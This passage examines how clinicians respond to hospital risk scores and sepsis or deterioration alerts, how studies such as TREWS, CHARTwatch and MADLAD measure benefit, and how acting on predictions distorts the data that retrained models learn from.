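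Fear of liability can lead a clinician either to act on a score or to set it aside. A nurse said that when Sepsis Watch started, some physicians asked the nurses whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, and worried that they could face a malpractice claim if a patient they had decided not to treat developed sepsis. Their worries seem to have eased as they got to know the programme. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual arrangement is unfair to clinicians, who may carry the legal blame for advice that they can neither fully understand nor control, but it does not measure how clinicians behave.

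The regret formula shows how this fear could change a physician's decision without changing what they believe. In the earlier example, a physician's regret ratings of 60 and 30 gave a threshold of 33%. If a recorded alert would make a missed case look worse in court, the rating for a missed case might rise from 60 to 90, and the threshold would fall to 25%. The physician would then treat a patient with a 30% risk whom they would not have treated before. A hospital that counts treatments after alerts would record this physician as trusting the score, even though only the threshold had changed. Some TREWS users also worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care and push clinicians into treating patients who did not need it.

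## How often do clinicians act on a score, and do patients benefit?

An alert helps a patient only if it is correct, a clinician acts on it and the action works. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, the alert correctly flagged 40 of the 50 who would deteriorate. If clinicians act on half of those 40 alerts and prevent deterioration in a fifth of the patients they act on, they prevent four deteriorations. The effective intervention rate is the share of correct alerts that clinicians act on and, by acting, prevent the outcome. Here it is 4 of 40, or 10%. Deteriorations on the ward would fall from 50 to 46, but a count that size typically varies by about seven by chance, so a real benefit this small would be very easy to miss.

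### What counts as a response

Published response rates are hard to compare because hospitals count different things. In their paper on the TREWS interviews, Henry and colleagues noted that clinicians respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts from most such systems, unless the hospital employs staff to review them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Acknowledging an alert may mean only clicking on it, and a doctor can treat the patient without doing so.

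Clinicians responded to TREWS alerts far more often. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the system for two years at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, where it flagged 31,591 of 469,419 visits. For 89% of the flagged visits, a clinician recorded on the alert page whether they thought the patient had sepsis, and for 73% they did so within three hours. Clinicians eventually confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but only about 27% of all alerts led to a confirmation within three hours.

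The 89% response rate includes alerts that doctors dismissed. Of the visits, 9,805 met criteria for sepsis that were applied afterwards. TREWS flagged 8,033 of these, and clinicians evaluated about 7,600 and confirmed sepsis in 5,388, or 55% of the 9,805. They also confirmed about as many alerts for patients who did not meet the criteria, some of whom may have had sepsis that the criteria missed.

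Pou-Prom and colleagues measured what staff did after alerts from CHARTwatch in Toronto. The hospital's plan called for vital signs every four hours, or six sets a day, but the researchers counted it as followed if staff took at least four sets in the 24 hours after an alert. Staff did this after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. This is a better measure than a click, but it lacks a comparison. Nurses already check sick patients often, so some of these patients would have had four sets without an alert.

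### Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed

Patients with sepsis did better when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert quickly. Henry and colleagues found that the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or left it unanswered. A 2022 study included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to a later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for other differences. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies a mortality of about 17.6% without prompt confirmation and 14.3% with it.

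Nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response in this study, although the 2026 commentary calls it a trial. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have based those choices partly on factors that also affect survival. Such confounding can produce a large difference in deaths even when confirming an alert has no effect on survival.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis each trigger an alert. Of these, 600 have a straightforward illness and a 10% risk of death, while 400 have several problems at once and a 25% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the straightforward cases but only 40% of the complicated ones, where the alert is harder to interpret. Suppose also that confirmation has no effect on survival.

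| | Promptly confirmed | Not promptly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward illness | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 12 deaths |
| Complicated illness | 160 patients, 40 deaths | 240 patients, 60 deaths |
| All | 640 patients, 88 deaths (13.8%) | 360 patients, 72 deaths (20.0%) |

Mortality is six percentage points lower in the confirmed group, nearly twice the difference in the TREWS study, even though the alert has saved nobody. If the record shows which patients had a complicated illness, researchers can compare patients whose illnesses were similarly complicated, and the difference disappears. They can't adjust for things that weren't recorded, such as how ill the patient looked.

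The pattern in this example is realistic. Among sepsis patients who went on to have a long course of antibiotics, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert in the evening or at night, or if the patient was severely ill overall. They were less likely to answer promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous day. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an alert that waits more than three hours because the team is overwhelmed. Such a team may give worse care with or without an alert.

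Some of the confounding probably has the opposite effect. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts for younger patients and for those without key symptoms of sepsis, who may have been less likely to die. If so, the patients with confirmed alerts started out sicker in some respects, and the comparison would understate the benefit of confirming an alert. Nobody can tell from these data which bias is larger.

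Confirming an alert is also hard to separate from deciding to treat. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may order antibiotics and confirm the alert within a few minutes. The record then shows an alert, a confirmation and prompt treatment in that order, although the doctor would have done the same without the alert. The 2022 result is good evidence that sepsis patients do better when doctors recognise the condition early, but much weaker evidence that TREWS caused that early recognition.

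### Before and after a system starts

A hospital can avoid this problem by comparing all high-risk patients before a system starts with all high-risk patients afterwards, whether or not clinicians followed the alerts. However, other changes over the same period can also affect the comparison.

*Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes an emergency department that introduced a tool to predict which patients would need admission. Afterwards, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%. The tool is very unlikely to have caused the increase, because staff rarely used it and the mix of patients had changed. The hospital might well have credited the tool for a similar drop.

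A Toronto team partly addressed this by including a comparison group in its evaluation of CHARTwatch, published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024. On the general internal medicine ward, the death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after the system started. After adjustment, their risk of death was 26% lower, though the confidence interval just reached no effect. On the hospital's heart, lung and kidney wards, which did not receive the alerts, the equivalent rate fell from 2.1% to 1.9%.

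If the other wards show what would have happened without CHARTwatch, only the extra improvement on its own ward can be attributed to it. That improvement was an estimated 21% reduction in risk, but the confidence interval ran from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. The result is encouraging but also compatible with no benefit.

The comparison wards may also have been a poor match. CHARTwatch started in the autumn of 2020, and Pou-Prom and colleagues report that the pandemic had mainly affected general internal medicine, which moved patients to other units and formed new teams. The outcome, deaths outside palliative care, could also fall without anyone living longer if CHARTwatch's daily email to the palliative care team leads more dying patients to receive palliative care.

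### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 hospitals

The largest recent study, in *NEJM AI*, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health, which announced it in July 2026 (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The hospitals had set up the Epic Deterioration Index to notify a rapid response team automatically when a patient reached the highest-risk category. These teams are critical care staff who come to the bedside of patients on ordinary wards.

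| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call during the stay | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The percentages in the table correspond to odds about 24% lower, so differences between the patients before and after seem to explain some of the drop.

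The extra calls alone are unlikely to explain the rest. An 18% reduction in the odds would bring mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while the number who had a call rose by 12.2 per 100. If the extra calls accounted for the whole reduction, roughly one in four of them saved a life, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care. Earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway could account for part of the benefit. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record. The researchers think the whole package lowered mortality, and the study's senior author credited "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

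Another possible explanation is how the hospitals defined the high-risk group. Patients are counted as high-risk based on their score, which uses nursing assessments and vital signs. If staff record these more often after training, brief bad readings may put patients who are not very ill into the group. For example, if 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the alerts began, and better charting then added 242 patients who all survived, mortality would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% with the same number of deaths. Adjusting for risk should remove some of this effect. There is no evidence that better charting enlarged the group here, but a hospital running its own evaluation should check whether the number of high-risk patients jumped when the alerts began.

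Patients whose scores stay just below the cut-off can serve as a comparison group. They are nearly as ill and share the same wards and nurses, but their scores don't trigger a call. If their mortality fell as much as that of patients above the cut-off, the cause was probably something other than the notifications, such as better staffing or a milder winter. If it stayed the same, the notifications are a more likely cause, although training focused on the highest-risk patients could produce the same pattern. The hospital system's announcement includes no figures for patients just below the cut-off.

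A before-and-after study of this size can show that deaths fell by more than chance would explain after a hospital introduced a system. It can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of everything introduced with it, including the training, alerts and response team. This matters much more to a hospital that would only switch on the score than to one that plans to adopt the other changes too.

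### Sending someone to look

The New Jersey hospitals tied the score to an action that is justified even when the risk is very low. Suppose a nurse estimates a patient's risk of dying at 1% and the score is 20%. With the invented 2% threshold for a bedside review, giving the score a weight of about 0.05 is enough to justify one, so even a nurse who thinks the score is nearly worthless should want the review.

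This may be why an index that ranked patients at Yale less well than NEWS did could still be useful. The team members don't have to trust the score, because they examine the patient and base treatment decisions on what they find. The automatic notification also bypasses the ward staff, so a busy or sceptical doctor can't delay it.

Even so, 62.5% of high-risk stays after the change had no rapid response call. Staff may have looked at the chart and decided a visit was unnecessary, or the patient may already have had a comfort care plan. Each visit also takes critical care staff away from other patients.

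### Trials that assigned the score at random

In a randomised trial, chance decides whether clinicians see the score, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, even in ways that no record captures. Few such trials of risk scores exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured effects on care or patients rather than accuracy alone, and only one of those three was randomised.

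*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the MADLAD trial, which ran at two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres from 2021 to 2024. It covered cases where an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. After the dispatcher selected the patients on a screen, a computer randomly showed or withheld which of them the model put at highest risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and chose which patient would get the ambulance.

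A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS, or tied for the highest, when staff measured their vital signs. The trial included 1,245 of these situations.

| How the choice was made | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 55.7% |
| By a dispatcher who did not see the model's choice | 62.5% |
| By a dispatcher who saw it | 68.3% |
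| By always following the model (calculated) | 72.2% |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high when dispatchers saw the model's choice (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Dispatchers without the model beat chance by seven percentage points. Seeing the model's choice added about six more, which nearly doubled their advantage over guessing.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model ranked highest 81% of the time when they saw its choice, and 54% of the time when they did not. So in 100 situations, seeing the model's choice changed about 27 decisions and led to about six more correct ones. The odds ratio would have been 1.56 if dispatchers had always followed the model, so by this measure, overruling it made the result worse on average.

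That estimate avoids much of the problem in the TREWS comparison. When a doctor ignores a sepsis alert, nobody learns how the patient would have done with treatment. In MADLAD, staff usually measured vital signs in every waiting patient, whoever got the ambulance first, so the researchers could work out whether the other choice would have been correct. The estimate is less reliable than the main result because the researchers added this analysis after the trial. Dispatchers may also have had good reasons for their choices that NEWS doesn't capture, such as a patient's severe pain.

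The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The patient the model ranked first had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, so dispatchers should have given the model more weight when its confidence was high. But they followed it in 81.7% of high-confidence cases and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, with no detectable effect from the label.

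The main result is fragile. The researchers stopped before reaching their target of 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. They filled in missing vital signs with a statistical method that has a random element, and Spangler and colleagues point out that changing the random starting number can change whether the result is statistically significant. Dispatchers may also have pressed the button again when the computer withheld the model's choice, since 200 of the 350 randomisations excluded for breaking the protocol had begun in the control group. Even so, the patients in the two groups looked similar.

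MADLAD shows that a score can improve a decision, but it doesn't show that patients benefit. All the patients in the trial had low priority, so sending the ambulance to one of them first may have made little difference to anyone's health.

Spangler and colleagues contrast their result with a 2021 randomised trial in which a machine-learning alert for cardiac arrest during emergency calls had no detectable effect. They cite call-takers' low compliance with the alerts as the explanation. That is plausible, but it does not prove that the alert would have worked if staff had followed it. Staff may have ignored it mostly when they had already recognised the arrest, or when the alert was wrong. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the ignored advice was right, as the MADLAD team did.

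### An accurate score that changed one treatment plan

The MARS-ED trial is a clearer null result. It tested RISKINDEX, a model that uses age, sex and the laboratory results available in the first two hours to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. Under the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, researchers were to count how often physicians changed a treatment plan because they had seen the score. Physicians did so for 1 of 644 patients, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar whether or not physicians saw the score.

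RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84 and ranked patients at least as well as the physicians' intuition, so inaccuracy does not explain this. But its score came with no recommended action. An emergency doctor who learns that a patient has a 15% risk of dying within a month still has to decide what to do differently, and there may often be nothing. The physicians had also already seen the laboratory results that the model used. In MADLAD, by contrast, the dispatcher had to choose between patients at that moment, and the model's output was the same kind of choice.

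A cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomly assigned whole groups of patients to the alert or to usual care, found a modest effect on treatment. The systematic review reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. By three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. If early antibiotics save lives in sepsis, some patients probably benefited, but faster treatment is not itself a health benefit. A full account would also include patients without sepsis who received antibiotics because of a false alert.

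Trials measure clinicians' choices and treatment times partly because deaths on a ward are rare. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 2.1% to 1.6%, the change on the Toronto ward. MARS-ED showed physicians the score for 644 patients, which was enough to find that they didn't change their plans but far too few to detect a modest effect on deaths.

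### Does the response last?

A response rate measured in a tool's first weeks may not last. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested a tool called SHAKED in an emergency department for four weeks. SHAKED uses several large language models to give advice and is not a risk score, but like a risk score it needs doctors' attention. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Doctors' use of the tool nevertheless fell from 68% to 30%, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

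The odds that a doctor opened SHAKED also dropped by 28% with each hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the fall within a shift, though doctors may also have fewer new decisions to make near the end. It doesn't easily explain the fall over four weeks, since doctors presumably worked similar shifts in the first week and the last. Some of them may have tried the tool, found it of little use and stopped.

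Other systems have kept their users for longer. CHARTwatch's pathway was used more widely after a year than at the start. In MADLAD, the odds that a dispatcher followed the model fell by about 2% a month. That decline could be due to chance, but if real it would add up to about a fifth over a year. Both systems showed people the result when they had a decision to make, whereas SHAKED depended on a doctor choosing to open it.

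### Which patients could a better score help?

The Danish preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* examines how much a hospital could gain by replacing NEWS with machine learning. It used records of 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals to predict death within 24 hours. The machine-learning model had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. Its greatest advantage in net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alerts, was equivalent to correctly identifying 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients.

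The final version, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, separates patients by their NEWS, and Yesil (2026) reports the results in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*. Among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, the model correctly identified at most 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among those with a NEWS of 7 or more, it correctly identified 78.1 more per 10,000, or about one more death for every 128 patients.

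The headline of that summary overstates the study's findings. The researchers calculated scores from old records, and no clinician saw or acted on the model's predictions. The result therefore shows where a better score could help if clinicians act on it and their actions work. A patient with a NEWS of 7 or more should already be getting urgent attention, so a more accurate risk estimate may not change their care. It might help the team decide which of several very sick patients to see first, much as the dispatchers did in Sweden.

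High-risk patients are also the easiest group in which to test whether a score saves lives. If the score really reduced mortality in New Jersey from 23.1% to 19.8%, a randomised trial would need about 2,400 high-risk patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The study at the 11 hospitals included 23,132 such patients.

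## How does acting on a score change the data the model learns from next?

When a clinician acts on a warning, the record doesn't show what would have happened if they hadn't. A model retrained on these records learns how patients do when clinicians respond to its scores. But a clinician deciding whether to respond needs to know the patient's risk if nobody does.

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues borrow a comparison between weather forecasts and oil price forecasts. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but a forecast that oil prices will rise can make people buy oil, which pushes the price up. Intensive care models are like the oil forecast because hospitals use them to change what happens. The prediction can then look too high or exactly right, depending on how clinicians respond to it.

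### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of cardiac arrest or death if nobody acts. Clinicians act on 60% of them, and the action prevents half the events among those patients. Of the 30 who would have had an event, 18 get the action and 9 of those are saved, so the record shows 21 events:

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share acted on × share prevented) = 30% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 21%.

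A prediction is self-defeating when a correct warning leads to care that prevents the outcome. A warning is correct if the patient would have had the outcome without that care. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with warnings would have had the outcome without care, clinicians act on 18 of those 30, and acting prevents the outcome half the time. The effective intervention rate is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the recorded risk is 21% instead of 30%. If clinicians were good at picking out those patients and acted on 24 of the 30, the rate would be 0.4 and the recorded risk 18%.

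In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used a published hospital model to simulate the effect of acting on a score. They took untreated patients whom the model had flagged, relabelled some as treated, and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The model's measured AUROC fell as they raised the probability of treatment and the probability that treatment prevented a bad outcome, although the model did not change.

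The same thing happens to the other accuracy measures. In the invented ward, the alert correctly flagged 40 of the 50 patients who would deteriorate. With an effective intervention rate of 0.3, clinicians prevent 12 of those 40 deteriorations, and those 12 alerts then appear in the record as false alerts.

| | If nobody acts on alerts | If clinicians prevent 12 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 28 |
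| False alerts | 95 | 107 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 74% |
| Deteriorations without an alert | 10 of 865 | 10 of 865 |

The last row doesn't change because nobody treated those patients differently. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds only if the model affects care through its alerts alone.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the more effective a model and the treatment that follows it are, the faster the model will appear to get worse. They also warned that refitting the model may not be the best response. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and blood pressure remains stable. The model then appears to overestimate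 risk in a later evaluation, so the hospital might drop it even though it was working.

A hospital could easily misuse this argument to defend a bad model. A fall from 30% to 21% could also mean that the patients were healthier, that usual care had improved or that the model never suited the hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how patient populations, standards of care and measurement methods change over time. To claim that a model looks worse because it succeeded, a hospital would need to know how often clinicians acted on correct warnings and how much their actions helped.

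### Retraining on patients who were treated

If developers retrain the model only on the new records, it gives the group a risk of 21%. That forecast is accurate if clinicians keep acting as before. But if the action is a transfer to intensive care, for which the invented threshold was 25%, clinicians who trust the new score will stop transferring these patients. The group's risk then goes back to 30%, the model's estimate rises to match at the next retraining, and the transfers resume.

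| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Share transferred | Events per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 60% | 21 |
| Second | 21% | 0% | 30 |
| Third | 30% | 60% | 21 |
| Fourth | 21% | 0% | 30 |

Each retrained version perfectly fits the records it learned from, but its predictions are off by nine percentage points once clinicians use it. Patients who arrive while the second or fourth version is running have nine more events per 100 than patients who arrive under the other versions.

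Liley and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed this practice, which they call naive updating. In their causal set-up, patients' characteristics affect the outcome. A hospital's use of a score adds a second causal path, in which the characteristics determine the score, the score influences interventions and the interventions change the outcome. A model fitted to the resulting data reflects both paths. It then replaces the score that created the second path, so its predictions no longer match what happens.

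They proved that repeated naive updating can end in a stable oscillation between two values, as in the table, or can converge to a point where the score predicts its own effect. In this example, each new score comes from the previous one:

next score = untreated risk × (1 − share acted on at the current score × share prevented).

The scores in the table oscillate because clinicians abruptly stop acting when the score drops below 25%. Suppose instead that clinicians have different thresholds, and that the share of patients they act on is always twice the score. They act on 60% of patients at a score of 30% and on 42% at a score of 21%. Successive versions of the model give scores of 30%, 21%, 23.7% and 22.9%, and settle at about 23.1%. At that score, clinicians act on 46% of patients, and 23.1% of all patients have an event.

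The model now looks perfectly calibrated, but the risk without action is still 30%, and clinicians prevent about seven events per 100 patients, down from nine. This could be worse for a hospital than the oscillation, because someone would probably notice a score that jumped by nine points at every update, but if the score had settled too low, a calibration check would not detect the problem.

Liley and colleagues also showed that a model's actual performance may get worse even while the methods for fitting it improve. In the example, the transfers stop because the second version is precise and gives 21%. They would have continued if it had been fitted less well, missed most of the change and given 28%.

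Keeping the old records in the training data delays the problem. A model trained on equal numbers of old and new records predicts a risk of 25.5%, just high enough for transfers to continue. But the observed rate in the next period is also 21%, and a model trained on all three periods predicts 24%, which is too low for transfers to continue.

A hospital can have a similar problem without retraining the model. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) points out that past patients' outcomes influence later patients' treatment when a hospital updates the model or the threshold. On the invented ward, a manager who wanted 30% of alerts to be true would see that only 21% were, and raise the cut-off. Some patients whom the alerts had been protecting would then no longer trigger one.

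### Predictions that bring about the outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction leads to care that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Suppose 100 patients in intensive care have a 40% risk of death under full treatment, and a model predicts that they will die. Clinicians withdraw treatment from half of them, and all 50 die. Of the 50 who stay on full treatment, 20 die. The record shows 70 deaths, 30 more than full treatment would have led to:

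recorded risk = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

If the model had wrongly put the risk at 70%, it would now look perfectly calibrated. Retraining makes the error worse. If the new score of 70% persuades clinicians to withdraw treatment from 80% of such patients, the recorded risk rises to 88%. In the self-defeating case, an underestimate led clinicians to do less, and the extra events raised the next score. Here nothing corrects the score, and each round leaves fewer fully treated patients whose outcomes could reveal the real risk.

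Looking only at those patients would give the right answer of 40% in this example, because clinicians chose at random. Real clinicians are more likely to withdraw treatment from patients who seem to be dying, so the ones they keep treating are probably healthier. Withdrawal can be the right decision, for example when a patient has refused further treatment. But after withdrawal, the record looks the same whether the patient was dying anyway or would have lived with treatment.

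*What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* points out that if 1,000 patients each have a predicted mortality of 90%, about 100 will survive, which matches the model's prediction. If clinicians withdrew life support from all 1,000 and everyone died, the same model would appear to underestimate mortality slightly.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case involving venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. When the model is retrained on records from 2020 to 2025, which include these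 deaths, it predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't find out because none of these patients receives it.

The case is simplified because it assumes that doctors never make exceptions, but its main point is convincing. The rule treats a high risk of death as evidence that ECMO won't help. That inference may hold for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but not for someone whose lungs could recover with support.

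A prediction can also be self-fulfilling in the data, without any effect on the patient's health, when the label includes the clinician's response. Many deterioration models count transfer to intensive care as an outcome. In the self-defeating example, clinicians transferred 60 of the 100 patients, and 12 of the other 40 had an event. If transfers count, the recorded event rate is 72% instead of 21%, with the same patients and the same care. CHARTwatch's training label included moves to intensive care and to palliative care, and its messages go to people who can arrange either. Retraining on that label could make the model look better mainly because staff had responded to it.

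### Outcomes that only a test can reveal

Some outcomes enter the record only if a clinician looks for them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of how predictions change the data they are based on, gives an example from lending. A bank that uses a model to approve loans later has repayment data only on the loans it approved. Similarly, a hospital has no record of such outcomes for patients whom nobody tested.

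Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, each include 100 patients with an infection that only a blood culture can detect. Because of chance differences in the original records, the model gives group A a risk of 12% and group B a risk of 8%. Clinicians test 80% of group A and 40% of group B, chosen at random within each group, and find 80 infections in A and 40 in B. If the records count untested patients as uninfected, the retrained model gives A a risk of 8% and B a risk of 4%. If clinicians then test only 20% of group B, its recorded risk falls to 2%, although 10% of its patients are still infected.

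Leaving untested patients out of the training data can bias the model because clinicians don't test at random. They usually test people who look ill, so a model trained only on tested patients tends to overestimate the risk for everyone else, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model did for heart attacks.

How long the error lasts depends on the disease. An untreated bloodstream infection often makes the patient so ill that somebody orders a culture and the case is recorded late, but a small heart attack may never be recorded.

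An alert can also add cases to the record when the label depends on what clinicians do, as Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis does. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and an alert prompts a doctor to send a culture and give antibiotics as a precaution. The patient may now meet the definition. If so, the alert counts as correct, and the next model learns from one more case labeled sepsis.

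### Clinicians' reactions as inputs

A model's inputs can change too. In what Fybish and Susnjak call a "feature feedback loop", a decision prompted by a model alters one of the model's inputs, which then affects the next decision. For example, an alert that leads nurses to take vital signs more often changes how often they check a patient, which CONCERN uses as an input, and the hours since the last measurement, which CHARTwatch uses.

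Suppose that before a hospital had alerts, nurses made hourly checks only on patients who worried them, and 15% of those patients deteriorated. The hospital then introduces alerts that call for hourly checks. Of the next 100 patients with hourly checks, 40 worried a nurse and have a 15% risk, while 60 only had an alert and have a 5% risk. The old model overestimates the risk for those 60 because, in its training data, only patients who worried a nurse had hourly checks. In the new records, nine of the 100 deteriorate, so a retrained model associates hourly checks with a 9% risk. It will then underestimate the risk for patients who worry a nurse.

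Ansari and colleagues explain that using clinicians' interventions as a model input can also make its predictions less accurate after deployment. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary model learns to associate treatment with higher risk. When an alert leads to effective treatment, the patient's score rises even though their actual risk falls. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it could make this error.

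Clinicians also affect which inputs are missing, because they decide which laboratory tests to order. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines what happens when a model starts to use laboratory results. In one of its experiments, the alert list caught far fewer of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results than it did after ordinary retraining. If staff using such a model wait for an alert before ordering tests, a patient could stay off the list because no tests were ordered.

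### False reassurance after a low score

Even a model's first version learns from patients who were receiving care. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) warned in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, a reply to Lenert and colleagues, that such a model can classify high-risk patients as low-risk because clinicians treated similar patients successfully in the past. They expect the problem to grow when developers update a successful model, since its warnings will have led to more of that treatment.

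Suppose patients on a drug combination have a daily blood test, and doctors adjust the doses whenever the result looks bad. About 4% of these patients develop a kidney injury. A model trained on their records predicts a 4% risk, and a doctor reassured by that figure cuts the tests to one every three days. The true injury rate rises to 12%. But if the less frequent tests detect only a third of the injuries, the recorded rate is still 4%, so the model still appears accurate.

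The 4% was accurate for patients who had daily tests, but it did not apply to the decision to stop testing daily. Sperrin and colleagues say that a clinician deciding whether to intervene mainly needs the "treatment-naïve" risk, which is the risk if nobody intervenes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) makes the slightly different assumption that the score is the risk under typical practice without a model. That risk is useful to a clinician considering adding something to usual care, such as a transfer. A clinician considering dropping part of usual care needs to know the risk without that part, and few sets of records include enough patients who went without it.

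### A harmful model with good discrimination

Hospitals often check a model after deployment by measuring its AUROC again. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that this check can miss serious harm. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after clinicians start using it to decide on treatment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before.

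In one hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment of patients with end-stage cancer, so it gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the people it would have helped. Doctors do reason this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

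In a hypothetical example of how the AUROC can rise, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

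Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, but the model ranks patients better than before. This is because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes them easier to tell apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme.

A useful model can appear less accurate once clinicians act on it. Suppose that, without treatment, 100 patients have a 30% risk of an event and another 100 have a 10% risk. If clinicians treat everyone in the first group and halve their risk to 15%, they prevent 15 events, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then remove it.

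The proof applies under strict conditions. Treatment and outcome are each yes or no, and the model divides patients into two groups by a single characteristic. Before deployment, clinicians treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's care changes, so the direction of the change in AUROC reveals whether the policy helped:

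| Treatment before | Who gets treatment now | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

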